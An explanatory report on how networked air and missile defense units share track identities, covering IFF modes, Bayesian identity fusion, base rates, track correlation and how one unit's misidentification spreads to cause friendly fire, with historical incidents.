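# Shared track misidentification and friendly fire in networked air and missile defense

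## What is a shared air picture, and how can it lead to friendly fire?

A shared air picture is the set of aircraft and missile tracks, each labeled with an identity, that several military units share by exchanging data over radio. A warship, a missile battery ashore and a radar plane each detect only part of the sky, so they pool their data to form one picture of what is flying, where it is going and whose it is. Air defense crews rely on that picture when they decide what to shoot at. If it is wrong about a friendly aircraft, they may shoot that aircraft down. Armed forces call this fratricide, or friendly fire. Shooting down a civilian airliner is not strictly fratricide, but it can happen in the same way.

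Often nearly everything in the sky is a friendly aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while the Patriot, the U.S. Army's mobile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, pointed out that with about 60 Patriot batteries deployed, there were millions of occasions on which a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft. With that many observations, even a very low error rate can lead to several mistakes. For example, a rate of one mistake per million observations would produce three mistakes on average over three million observations.

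### From radar echo to missile launch

Suppose an aircraft is approaching a defended port. A radar sends out pulses and picks up an echo, which is only a detection. Under the doctrine in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a computer or a human operator has to evaluate detections before they become a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and course, built from repeated detections. Crews then work from the track and may never see the aircraft itself.

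In *Air Picture*, his account of how a U.S. homeland air defense sector works, Tuttle describes a job split between two squadrons. Technical staff screen data from many sources, shut off any stream that has gone bad and fuse the rest into tracks. The crew at the displays then has to confirm that a track represents something airborne, and not birds, weather or a radar fault, and try to work out the aircraft's type and nationality. Tuttle notes that they do both "time permitting" and go on judging whether the track is a threat even when those answers are missing.

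This work produces an identity label, such as friend, unknown, assumed hostile, hostile or a type of missile. Some of the evidence for it comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies, and some from where and how the aircraft flies. The whole process of deciding what an object is and whose it is is called combat identification. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff definition, the characterization must be accurate enough to support a decision to fire or hold fire. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* reports that a new edition of the doctrine appeared in April 2023 with one word of this definition changed. The commander decides how much confidence an identification requires, and that level can change. Against a mass raid by aircraft and cruise missiles, a commander may accept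 weaker identification, and more risk of friendly fire, so that no attacker gets through.

The unit next sends the track and its label over a data link, a radio network that carries such messages in a fixed format. Stevens, in *Single Integrated Air Picture*, names Link 16 as the main data link the U.S. services use. Each track has a number that every unit on the link can use to refer to it. A receiving unit may already be tracking the same aircraft with its own radar, so its computer has to decide whether the incoming track and the local one describe one object or two, a step called correlation. If correlation goes wrong, the display shows one aircraft as two, or two as one.

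An operator's screen shows each track as a symbol, a number and a few figures for height, speed and course. U.S. doctrine requires three separate permissions before a launch. Identification authority is the power to assign the track's identity. Commit authority allows a commander to order preparations, such as sending a fighter to intercept or telling a battery to track the target. Only engagement authority permits firing, and a headquarters that also holds commit authority must still make the decision to fire separately.

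*Patriot Air Defense System*, a U.S. Army manual chapter from about 2000, describes how a Patriot battery engages a target. The radar sends track data to a computer in the battery's control van, and the system classifies each target as unknown, friendly or hostile. If a target is classified as hostile, the computer can order a launcher to fire. It then steers the missile close to the target, where the missile's own seeker acquires the target. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires on a target classified as hostile unless an operator intervenes in time, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

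### Who sits where

A warship's crew monitors and controls its sensors, weapons and data links from one compartment, the combat information center. Some operators watch air tracks and assign or question their labels, others manage the data links, and an officer responsible for air warfare combines their reports. A tactical action officer directs the ship's weapons on behalf of the captain, who keeps the final authority or delegates it beforehand. In principle, people who disagree about a track can talk it through across the room or over the ship's internal voice circuits.

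The Army spreads the same work over several vehicles and several levels of command. The lowest level is the firing battery, which has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control van called the Engagement Control Station. According to *FM-44-15-1*, a U.S. Army manual from the 1980s, the van is the only station in the battery with a crew during the air battle. A few people under a tactical control officer therefore do the work that a roomful of people does on a ship.

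The battalion headquarters, one level above the battery, runs the air battle from its own van, the Information and Coordination Central. A tactical director and an assistant work at its consoles, with a panel between them that shows every battery's status. A battalion normally has six batteries, though the one in the U.S. Army's *Japan Patriot battalion fields first operational Dismounted Patriot Information Coordination Central* has four, all on Okinawa. The headquarters sends them identification and engagement orders. In the system as the U.S. Army described it around 2000, the headquarters also connected them to the wider network. Batteries could use only Patriot's internal data language, while the battalion van could exchange tracks with its brigade, with Air Force control centers, and over links that ships and aircraft also used. A battery that lost contact with its battalion had little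 information beyond what its own radar provided. The Defense Science Board found that a battery in 2003 could be "very much alone", and that in some cases even the connection to its battalion was weak.

Battalion and brigade generally kept three circuits open for the air battle. One carried automatic data exchange, the tactical directors used another to discuss identity, and their assistants used the third to discuss engagements. The voice circuits allow a person to explain why a track looks hostile and a listener to object.

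The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, normally delegates the authority to permit firing to an area air defense commander, who may pass it on to regional or sector commanders on land or at sea. Patriot battalions work under the operational control of the Air Force, and an Army fire control officer sits with the controlling authority as the battalions' single point of contact. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want that officer to have a dedicated seat, a display of the common picture, and voice circuits, so that clearance to fire is free of error.

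The higher headquarters can use centralized or decentralized control over the battery. Under centralized control, the battery must ask permission to engage each target. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors the battery and steps in only by exception, for instance to save a friendly aircraft. A battery that has lost voice, data and text contact with its headquarters operates autonomously. Its commander then takes full responsibility but must still follow the rules and orders already in force.

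Who must approve a shot also depends on what the crew thinks the target is. In the Joint Chiefs' example, missile units may engage ballistic missiles themselves, since these leave little time to ask, while authority over enemy aircraft normally stays at sector level or above. A battery that mistakes a friendly jet for a ballistic missile could therefore fire without review by the people who would have reviewed a shot at a jet. Practice can be stricter than this example. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot, a restriction dating from the 2003 shootdowns.

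### Why forces share tracks

No single radar covers enough area, because hills and the curve of the earth hide low-flying aircraft from radars on the ground or on ships. A radar plane can detect these aircraft and pass the tracks down. Earlier warning gives people on the ground time to take shelter and crews time to check a doubtful track. The U.S. Navy started work on linking the air defenses of its ships in 1977, because a new generation of shipboard systems needed closer coordination. Lee, Lundy and Krill recall that the need to integrate all the air defense systems in an area, whichever service owned them, was already clear then, though the first work dealt only with the Navy.

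Sharing tracks can also give one object several track numbers, which a good shared picture prevents. Fairbairn (2006), presenting the Pentagon's program for a single integrated air picture, gave the rule that each object must have "one, and only one, track identifier". Otherwise, two batteries may waste missiles on the same target. Worse, the display may label an aircraft as a friend under one number and as unknown under another.

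A shared air picture is also meant to reduce mistaken shots. One unit may know the identity of a friendly aircraft that another cannot identify, and a headquarters that can see a missile battery's tracks can stop a bad engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count accurate and consistent identification among the things that lower the risk of friendly fire. The simple way to protect friendly fighters from friendly missiles is to keep them in separate zones. Their doctrine allows a joint zone, where fighters and missile batteries engage targets in the same airspace, only when commanders have high confidence in the shared picture. This trade-off is reasonable, but the fighters then rely on the picture instead of separation, so they have less protection if it fails.

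These benefits depend on the exchange working. The Defense Science Board thought it often did not. People tended to assume that systems routinely shared data and matched their targets, but the links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". The Army has kept working toward this kind of exchange. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *GTRI Supports Development of Army’s Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS)* (2025) describes a move to a fire control network that integrates sensors and weapons wherever they are on it.

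### Four ways an identification can fail

"Misidentification" covers several quite different events. This report sorts them into four types, based on where the wrong belief came from and how it reached the people who acted on it. These types are the report's own and don't come from military doctrine.

A *lone error* is a misidentification that one unit makes without receiving a wrong label from another unit. Suppose a battery with a broken data link tracks a friendly bomber descending toward it, and its computer classifies the bomber as an incoming missile. The crew fires, even though a battery forty miles away displays the same bomber as a friend.

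A *copied label* is a wrong identity that other units or operators adopt from whoever first assigned it. For example, an operator on a destroyer marks a cargo plane as assumed hostile because it has strayed from its route, and the label is shared with other ships over the data link. Two frigates that had listed the plane as unknown now display it as assumed hostile, and neither crew checks its identity again.

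*Common-cause agreement* occurs when separate sensors or people agree because they share a flaw. From outside, it looks much the same as agreement produced by copying, but it requires no copying. For example, two batteries with no link between them run the same software, and each classifies the same friendly jet as a missile. Their commander receives two separate reports and takes the second as confirmation of the first.

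In a *wrong-track error*, someone attaches correct information to the wrong object. For example, a radar plane correctly reports that the northern of two aircraft has just fired on a patrol boat. The operator who receives the message selects the southern aircraft, a friendly tanker, and marks it hostile.

These categories can overlap. A lone error or a wrong-track error becomes a copied label as soon as others adopt it from the link. The cause can't be seen on the final display, because five screens showing "hostile" look the same whether five crews reached that view separately or four of them took it from the fifth. Telling the cases apart requires a record of who assigned the label first, what each crew had from its own sensors, and when. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Marking where a label came from may help against copying, but it doesn't help when two batteries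 have the same faulty software. Those batteries need to be supplemented with a different kind of sensor or classification method.

### Independent checks or repeated judgments

The central question about any shared air picture is whether the network adds independent checks or repeats one judgment to more people. Suppose a crew mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy once in every 100 encounters, and nobody fires unless a second crew with the same error rate agrees. If the two crews judge independently, both are wrong once in 10,000 encounters. If the second crew merely adopts the first crew's label, both are wrong once in 100, so the second crew prevents no errors, though its agreement may increase confidence in the label.

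Shared flaws fall in between, though closer to the bad end than one might expect. If half of each crew's errors come from a common defect and half from separate causes, both crews are wrong about once in 200 encounters, almost always because of the common defect. The same reasoning applies to an AI-fused picture, in which machine-learning models combine sensor data and propose or assign identities for many units at once. The number of units that receive a label is little evidence that the label is correct if one model produced it and nobody has other evidence to check it against.

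Requiring two crews to agree independently before anyone fires also means that more real attackers go unengaged. If each crew fails to recognize one attacker in ten, 19 in a hundred go unengaged under this rule, compared with 10 with a single crew.

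## How does a radar contact come to be labelled friend, hostile or missile?

A radar echo shows that something is in the air and how it is moving, but not whose it is. Crews and their computers judge that from other evidence: coded radio replies, the routes and heights that planners set, the object's speed and path, the fine detail of its echo, its own emissions, and sometimes another pilot's visual identification. Much of this evidence can show that an aircraft is friendly, but very little can show that it is hostile, so crews mostly infer hostility from the absence of friendly signs and from behavior that looks threatening.

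### What an IFF reply proves

An IFF reply also shows where the aircraft is. The delay before the reply arrives gives the distance, and the antenna of the interrogator, the device that requested the reply, gives the bearing. A computer then attaches the reply to the radar track at that position. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists five IFF modes, which can operate together or alone.

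| Mode | Content of the reply | Encrypted? | What a correct reply shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two-digit code, usually for a mission or type of aircraft | No | The transponder is set to the expected military code |
| 2 | Four-digit code for a unit or individual aircraft | No | The same, for a particular unit or aircraft |
| 3 | Four-digit code from air traffic control, for civil and military aircraft | No | Which flight this is, but not its allegiance |
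| 4 | Coded answer to an encrypted challenge | Yes | The transponder holds the current secret key |
| 5 | Encrypted answer in a newer signal format, sometimes with identity and position | Yes | The same, with a signal that is harder to imitate or jam |

Anyone with a suitable receiver can record a reply in Modes 1 to 3 and imitate it. A genuine reply can also end up on the wrong track, as a stray Mode 2 reply did aboard USS Vincennes in 1988. Modes 4 and 5 are much harder to fake, because forces change the keys on a schedule and a transponder without the current key cannot reply. A valid reply in either mode means the contact is a friend, unless the transponder has been captured or the reply has been attached to the wrong track.

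A missing reply does not show that an aircraft is hostile. An enemy bomber will not answer a Mode 4 challenge, but neither will an airliner, which carries no Mode 4 equipment, or a friendly jet with a failed transponder, an expired key or an antenna blocked by its own fuselage in a turn. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, notes that an aircraft with faulty Mode 4 appears on a Patriot as "unknown" rather than "friendly". Crews may not know that their IFF has failed. The crew of the British Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003 did not know. An investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) blamed "expectation and false belief" aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg that its IFF was working.

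In 2003 the Patriot's computer treated a missing reply to an identification query as one characteristic of a hostile missile, according to the Ministry of Defence. This is partly reasonable, because missiles never reply, but silence is weaker evidence of a missile when friendly aircraft often fail to reply too. If one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to reply, silence is 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, but only three times as likely if one in three fails to reply.

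The reliability of Mode 4 therefore matters, and the Defense Science Board found that the system "performed very poorly" in Iraq. Many training exercises had already shown the same weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Its public summary gives no reply rate, so readers cannot calculate from it how strongly a missing reply that spring indicated that an aircraft was not friendly.

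### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

Mode 4 had been in use for about 40 years when the U.S. Navy began development testing of its replacement, Mode 5. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, listed short range, self-interference and doubts about the encryption among Mode 4's problems. Mode 5 has a new signal format, new encryption and two features meant to reduce friendly fire. The first is a random delay before each reply. Without it, two aircraft flying close together would reply at almost the same moment, and their signals would overlap at the receiver. The second is "lethal interrogation", a final interrogation before firing that a Mode 5 transponder answers even if its crew has left it in standby. A friendly aircraft will still fail to reply if its transponder has no power, and lethal interrogation does not help identify airliners.

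*Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a fiscal 2009 report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), found that the early equipment produced false targets, swapped tracks and was less reliable than required. Results were better in June 2013, when U.S. and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties in a two-week test off the U.S. East Coast. Fighters, helicopters and radar planes from several services and manufacturers could question and answer each other. DOT&E's fiscal 2014 report, *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, found deficiencies in two systems that fire long-range missiles from the surface, Patriot and the Navy's shipboard Aegis. Neither could make full use of lethal interrogation. The Aegis ship could not join the test at first because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Some command systems also could not pass a Mode 5 identity directly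 over Link 16, because the services had not all adopted the same edition of the message standard.

The U.S. National Security Agency, NATO and the Joint Chiefs of Staff required aircraft in service to change from Mode 4 to Mode 5. The trade publication ExecutiveBiz gave the deadline as June 30, 2020. The British procurement agency DE&S explains that each country equips its own forces, so a coalition has full coverage only when its slowest member has changed over. Equipment is still being replaced. D'Urso (October 2026) reported in *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration* that a new combined interrogator and transponder for the F-16 had passed certification as a separate unit, but the U.S. Air Force still had to test it on the aircraft. The new unit succeeds older ones, and F-16s had already worked with Mode 5 in the 2013 test.

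The most recent documented faults lie between the transponder and the operator's screen, so better encryption would not have fixed them. The Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg, which shot down a U.S. fighter in December 2024, recorded stale IFF video, missing Mode 5 displays, and IFF data that did not correlate with the network over which ships share radar measurements. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) quotes a Navy official as saying that the IFF interoperability problem appeared "across the board" and not just on cruisers. Another officer put spending on Aegis corrections since the incident at more than $55 million.

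Friendly fire has continued in 2026, but IFF's role is still unknown. On March 2, three U.S. F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. U.S. Central Command attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defenses, while press reports blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, which also carries IFF. On December 4, an F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary finding that the ejection followed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

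### Routes, heights and flight paths

Planners can also protect friendly aircraft without using electronics, by publishing a corridor for them to fly in, with set heights, speeds and times. Missile crews treat an aircraft that keeps to the corridor as probably friendly. The Defense Science Board wanted such corridors for returning aircraft as a second layer of protection while engineers repaired Mode 4. The corridors would protect a jet whose crew did not know its transponder had failed.

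Keeping to a corridor is weak evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy who has watched a few returning raids can follow the same route. Leaving the corridor is even weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly pilot with battle damage or little fuel may take the shortest way home. The method also fails if the battery has an old copy of the plan. Airliners can be checked in a similar way against published airways and filed flight plans, but they often depart late.

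Speed and flight path are most useful for identifying a contact when they are extreme. An object falling from above the atmosphere at several times the speed of sound is not an airliner or a fighter. The categories overlap at lower altitudes and speeds. For example, an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's signal, descends toward the radar at high speed, and so does a jet approaching a runway behind the battery.

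Whoever writes the criteria decides how much overlap to accept. The Patriot's criteria in 2003 covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, so they were very broad. The British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria would have reduced false labels but could have missed a weapon that intelligence had overlooked.

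### Aircraft that do not answer

IFF requires the target's cooperation, but non-cooperative identification methods do not. Some of these methods extract more information from the radar echo. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine modulate the echo at a regular frequency. For example, 30 blades turning 100 times a second produce a modulation of 3,000 cycles per second. A computer compares this frequency with a library of known engines. The radar needs a line of sight into the engine's intake or exhaust, so the method often fails when the aircraft is viewed from the side.

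Another technique uses a radar signal with a wide band of frequencies. It can separate points along the line of sight that are at least the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth apart, or about one meter for 150 megahertz. A 20-meter fighter then appears as a row of about 20 cells, with peaks where the nose, intakes and tail reflect strongly. The pattern changes as the aircraft turns, so the library has to include patterns from many angles.

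At best, both techniques identify the type of aircraft. The type shows whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile only if just one side flies it. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, and Kuwait and the United States both fly the F/A-18.

A ship or aircraft can also pick up a target's radar signal and compare its frequency and pulse pattern with a library of known transmitters. The signal from a missile's homing radar is about as close as any sensor comes to direct evidence of an attack. But a single receiver usually measures direction and not distance, so if two aircraft lie on the same bearing, an operator may attach the signal to the wrong one, which is called a wrong-track error. The absence of a signal again means little, because friendly pilots also switch their radars off.

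If other means leave a contact's identity open, a pilot can fly close enough to identify it by sight. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) describes this as standard procedure in Western air forces and adds that a wrong code or a broken transponder is not sufficient reason to fire. A missile battery can't do this itself. It needs a nearby fighter and several minutes, and against a ballistic missile it has neither. Visual identification can also be wrong. In April 1994, two U.S. F-15 pilots flew past two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Soviet-built Hinds and shot both down, killing 26 people.

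### Combining the evidence

The simplest way to turn all this into a label is a fixed rule. A rule might label an object a missile if it gives no IFF reply, is outside every corridor and is descending toward the battery faster than a set speed. Such rules are quick, and a crew can learn them and predict what the system will do. But each condition is either met or not, so an object that barely qualifies gets the same label as one that qualifies easily. The rule also doesn't account for how many friendly aircraft are in the area.

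NATO's standard, *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), uses probabilities instead. It is usually known by its number, STANAG 4162, and now has a newer edition. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (2000), the engineers Stroscher and Schneider explain the logic of a draft they helped develop. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (2018), written for Airbus by the engineer Bodenmüller, sets out the full calculation.

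The computer first decides which track a piece of sensor data belongs to. It then looks up how often that sensor would give that result for each kind of object. Since an IFF interrogator and a radar receiver distinguish different things, a further table translates their results into common categories, such as own forces, enemy and non-aligned. The computer multiplies the figures for each category together, and then multiplies by the share of traffic that planners expect from that category, which the standard calls the Force Mix Ratio. This is Bayes' theorem:

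P(category | evidence) = P(category) × P(evidence | category) ÷ the sum of the same product over all categories

The figures below are invented. An aircraft gives no Mode 4 reply, and is then found flying fast outside the corridor.

| | Own forces | Enemy | Non-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of traffic | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Chance of no Mode 4 reply | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Probability after the missing reply | 31% | 14% | 55% |
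| Chance of flying fast outside the corridor | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Probability after both | 20% | 72% | 7% |

Based on the missing reply alone, the aircraft is most likely neither friendly nor hostile, but it is more than twice as likely to be friendly as hostile. The flight path then changes these probabilities.

To turn the 72% probability that the aircraft is an enemy into a label, the computer uses a table of losses, which sets a penalty for each wrong decision. Suppose that calling a friend or an airliner hostile carries a penalty of 100 points, leaving an enemy as "unknown" carries 30, and other outcomes carry none. The expected penalty is then about 28 points for "hostile" and 22 for "unknown", so the system recommends "unknown" even though the aircraft is probably an enemy. During a mass raid, the commander may use another table in which a missed enemy carries 60 points. The expected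 penalty for "unknown" then rises to about 43, and the system recommends "hostile" on the same evidence.

The label therefore combines evidence with somebody's judgment of acceptable risk, and a unit that receives only the label can't separate the two. Bodenmüller makes a related complaint that Link 16 carries the final result but not its basis. The NATO process lets units exchange the sensor probabilities before anyone has interpreted them.

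Multiplying is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the category. Stroscher and Schneider build on this assumption, but it can fail for IFF. Suppose that the aircraft in the example answers neither Mode 4 nor Mode 1, and that each mode fails in 5% of friendly aircraft. If the failures are independent, the two missing replies reduce the probability that the aircraft is a friend to 2%. But if one dead power supply silences both modes, the second missing reply adds nothing, and the probability stays at 31%. The same holds when two batteries question the same broken transponder, which is a case of common-cause agreement. The 2009 standard has a chapter on dependencies between sources, but a system can allow only for the dependencies its designers have thought of.

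There is little public evidence that the process works in practice. Stroscher and Schneider tested a prototype in a German air defense control center with simulated and live data. They found that imprecise starting probabilities did little harm as long as the sensors were well understood, and that the system reliably detected contradictory evidence. But they give no error rates, and they had helped create the method they were assessing. They also warn that live data differed from what the specifications suggested, and that only intensive testing could set the parameters properly. There is little time for such testing in a war against an unfamiliar enemy.

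### When real missiles are rare

The expected mix of traffic matters most when one category is very rare. The 2003 war involved 41,000 coalition sorties and nine missile engagements, or more than 4,500 sorties for each missile. A hypothetical classifier that caught all nine missiles and mislabelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile would produce about four false alarms, so nine of its 13 missile labels, or 69%, would be correct. If it mislabelled one sortie in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms and only 18% of its missile labels would be correct. For 99% to be correct, it could mislabel no more than about one sortie in 450,000.

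This calculation gives each sortie one chance of a wrong label, but several batteries may track the same aircraft for many minutes, so the error rate for each observation has to be even lower. However, many sorties never came near a Patriot. The shooting record looks better than the worse of the two examples, since Patriots fired on nine missiles and, in two incidents, on coalition aircraft. But that record leaves out any aircraft that the system mislabeled and a crew let pass.

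The same classifier would do well in a war with more missiles. With 900 missiles among the 41,000 sorties, 96% of missile labels would be correct even at an error rate of one in 1,000. The Defense Science Board made much the same point about Patriot, saying that its largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Crews that learn to trust the missile label in exercises with many missiles will trust it too much when most contacts are aircraft.

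As a safeguard, Bodenmüller's version of the NATO process can alert the operator when sensor data strongly indicate a category that the Force Mix Ratio makes very unlikely. The operator then needs time to investigate, and the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute.

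## How does one unit's label become everyone's label?

Normally only one unit at a time reports a given aircraft on a data link, and the other units either display that report unchanged or merge it with their own radar track. One crew's label can therefore reach the whole force without anyone else examining the aircraft. The choice of reporting unit depends on how well each unit can locate the aircraft, which is a poor guide to how well the unit can identify it.

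### The duty to report

When a frigate is the first unit to detect an aircraft, its computer gives the track a number from a block that planners reserved for that ship, so that no other unit uses the same number for something else. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a U.S. military guide to Link 16, tracks on the older Link 11 use octal numbers (digits 0 to 7) from 0200 to 7777, 3,968 in all. Link 16 track numbers have a fifth character and can include letters, so many more are available, but units that work on both links keep to their Link 11 block to avoid confusion.

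The shorter Link 11 range can fill up quickly. A Patriot battalion headquarters needs a block of 512 track numbers, so seven battalions would take 90% of the range. Computers reuse freed numbers, and a person who remembers the old meaning may read data about the wrong aircraft. The best-known case is the reuse of number 4474 near USS Vincennes in 1988. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) supported the captain's argument that a track-number problem contributed to that shootdown.

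The frigate now has reporting responsibility, so it sends updates on the track while other ships that see the aircraft do not. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) describes when this duty passed to another ship on Link 11. Each ship's computer gave its track a quality score of up to 7. The first ship to report kept the duty until it lost the track, or until its score had dropped by two points and another ship's score was at least two points higher. If the frigate started at 6, a cruiser with a 7 would not report the track until the frigate's score had fallen to 4.

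Requiring a gap of two keeps the duty from passing back and forth with every small change, but it caused trouble when the first Aegis cruiser joined the fleet in 1983. The scores reflected how often a radar updated the track and who had detected the aircraft first, not how accurate the radar was. An older ship that saw the aircraft first could therefore keep a ship with a much better radar from taking over the duty. The Navy's solution was "Dial-A-TQ", a setting that caps a ship's score. If the Aegis ship may score 7 and everyone else at most 5, the Aegis tracks take precedence. The whole group then gets the better radar's data, along with any identification mistakes that ship's crew makes.

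Link 16 has a finer scale, from 0 to 15, on which each value stands for a set range of positional accuracy. The top value requires accuracy better than 50 feet. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center, a Link 11 score depends on the accuracy of the sensor, the time since its last update, the speed of the track, and how well the reporting unit knows its own position. Neither scale measures identity, so a track can have the highest quality score and still have the wrong label.

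When the duty to report a track passes from one ship to another, the track normally keeps its number and label. Lee and colleagues count this stability as a benefit, which it is if the label is right. But a ship that has studied the aircraft and agrees with the label sends nothing, and neither does a ship that has never looked at it, so someone who sees "hostile" on the link and hears no objection can't tell how many people have checked.

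### Deciding that two tracks are one aircraft

A ship's computer correlates an incoming report with its own radar track by comparing their positions, heights, courses and speeds, and merges the two if the differences fall within a set window. If two radars each have a typical error of half a mile in any direction, their reports on the same aircraft will typically differ by about 0.7 miles and occasionally by two, so a two-mile window catches nearly all true matches. However, two jets flying a mile apart also fit inside that window. A narrower one would separate the jets but would more often leave one aircraft with two tracks.

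Misaligned sensors make this much worse. A radar that is one degree off north shows an aircraft 100 miles away nearly two miles from its true position. In the 1980s, ships and aircraft also knew their own positions only to within a few miles, and Lee and colleagues report that the same aircraft would then appear as several tracks. Masinsin, a U.S. Marine Corps major, adds in *The Single Integrated Air Picture* (2000) that units kept tracks in different coordinate grids and to different time standards. A one-second disagreement shifts the reported position of an aircraft flying at 480 knots by about 250 meters.

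The Navy corrects misalignment through gridlock, in which each unit adjusts its coordinates to match those of one reference unit. The computer has to find aircraft that both units are tracking and work out how far to shift and rotate one picture to fit the other. But it can't easily find the shared aircraft until the pictures line up. A system from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory solved this by first making a rough fit of the two whole patterns of tracks, then refining it with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate with each new measurement.

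The laboratory measured at least 98% correct correlations and fewer than 1% false ones. If these rates apply to each track, a picture with 300 aircraft could contain six unmerged duplicates and two or three wrong mergers. Gridlock also aligns units with the reference unit, whose own position may be wrong. If that position is off by two miles, the tracks will all match but be two miles off. This shared error can make a friendly aircraft or an airliner appear to have left its corridor.

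Good alignment doesn't help if messages don't arrive. Engineers who studied data from 20 battle group operations found that Link 11 connected reliably only 61% of the time on average, and that the lost data led to duplicate tracks and conflicts between ships. Sending the same data on four radios at once raised the figure to 97%. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, only four ships had the new equipment and most units on the wider network lacked it, so the force as a whole did not benefit.

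When one aircraft has duplicate tracks, the IFF reply may attach to only one of them and leave the other unknown. When a false merger combines two aircraft into one track, they share a label, and an airliner can inherit the label of a fighter. The error stays on one ship if that ship's computer merges the tracks only for its own display, but if the reporting unit merges them, everyone else receives a single track.

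Link 16 has one message that tells units which duplicate track to keep and which to drop. A separate "association" message, listed in Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), records that two track numbers seem to refer to the same contact. It leaves both numbers in place, and a unit can cancel it later. Association seems safer when two tracks have conflicting labels, because the disagreement stays visible.

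### Crossing, stale and missing tracks

Labels are attached to tracks, so two aircraft can swap labels when they cross. Between radar updates, the computer predicts where each aircraft should be and assigns each new echo to the nearest prediction. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 1.6 nautical miles in 12 seconds. If an airliner and a fighter cross within that interval and one turns, each echo may lie closer to the other aircraft's prediction. The tracks continue smoothly, but the airliner now has the fighter's label and the fighter has the airliner's. The next report sends this wrong-track error to the other units on the network. A fresh IFF interrogation can expose the swap if at least one of the aircraft replies.

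A stale track is one that the computer keeps moving along its last known course after the radar has lost the aircraft. If the aircraft turns away, the symbol keeps moving across empty sky with its label still attached, and the system may merge it with another aircraft that comes near. The track's quality score should fall as the last update ages, which gives an alert operator some warning. Units without sensors can also send tracks that are not in real time, and Link 16 marks these with a quality of zero.

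Some aircraft never reach the display. Masinsin notes that the Marine Corps' air operations module could hold 250 tracks and discarded any further reports. Air traffic in exercises off Virginia exceeded that number. Patriot added to the load because it tracked every radar return in its area. The Air Land Sea Application Center warned that this could saturate other units, and that Patriot crews had no manual means of correlating tracks and might not notice the problem. Filters reduce the load but can also remove the report that would have identified a friend.

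### Who can change a label

On the ships that Lee and colleagues describe, an operator usually evaluated and labeled each track by hand. Link 11 could carry six labels: friend, assumed friend, hostile, assumed enemy (or "suspect"), evaluated unknown, and "pending" for a track not yet judged. Link 16 added "neutral", which suits airliners. A ship that forwards a neutral track to Link 11 has to relabel it as one of the older six.

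Suppose a destroyer reports a plane as suspect, while a frigate has already labelled it neutral. The frigate's crew can use a Link 16 track management message to report an identity conflict. They can also ask the destroyer for an update, send the IFF data they have collected, or talk to its crew by voice. The same type of track management message can change the identity on the link, but the commander with identification authority has to decide which label is right.

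The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Data Network Operations* (2014) assigns a joint track data coordinator to find conflicts and help resolve them. It attributes problems to systems that don't work together properly, services that have implemented the message standard differently, and operator error. A coordinator can see that two ships give the same track different labels, but the ships usually have the evidence about the aircraft needed to decide between them.

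This procedure also starts only if a second crew has formed a different view. If the frigate's own label is still "pending", it doesn't conflict with the destroyer's label, and the frigate may simply adopt that label. This is likely to be common on busy days. Lee and colleagues describe pictures with more than 100 tracks, most of them airliners, that made overwhelming demands on operators' attention. Crews are therefore least likely to challenge a copied label when the sky is most crowded.

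One response was to have a computer assign and recheck labels. The Johns Hopkins laboratory built such a system from ranked rules about airways, borders, speed, height and IFF replies, and installed a prototype on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal. The system rechecked each track periodically and could change its label. It allowed for radar error so that labels wouldn't keep switching back and forth. For example, a rule about exceeding 500 knots might take effect only above 520 and lapse only below 480. Operators could override any label because they might have information the system lacked, such as that someone was talking to the pilot by radio.

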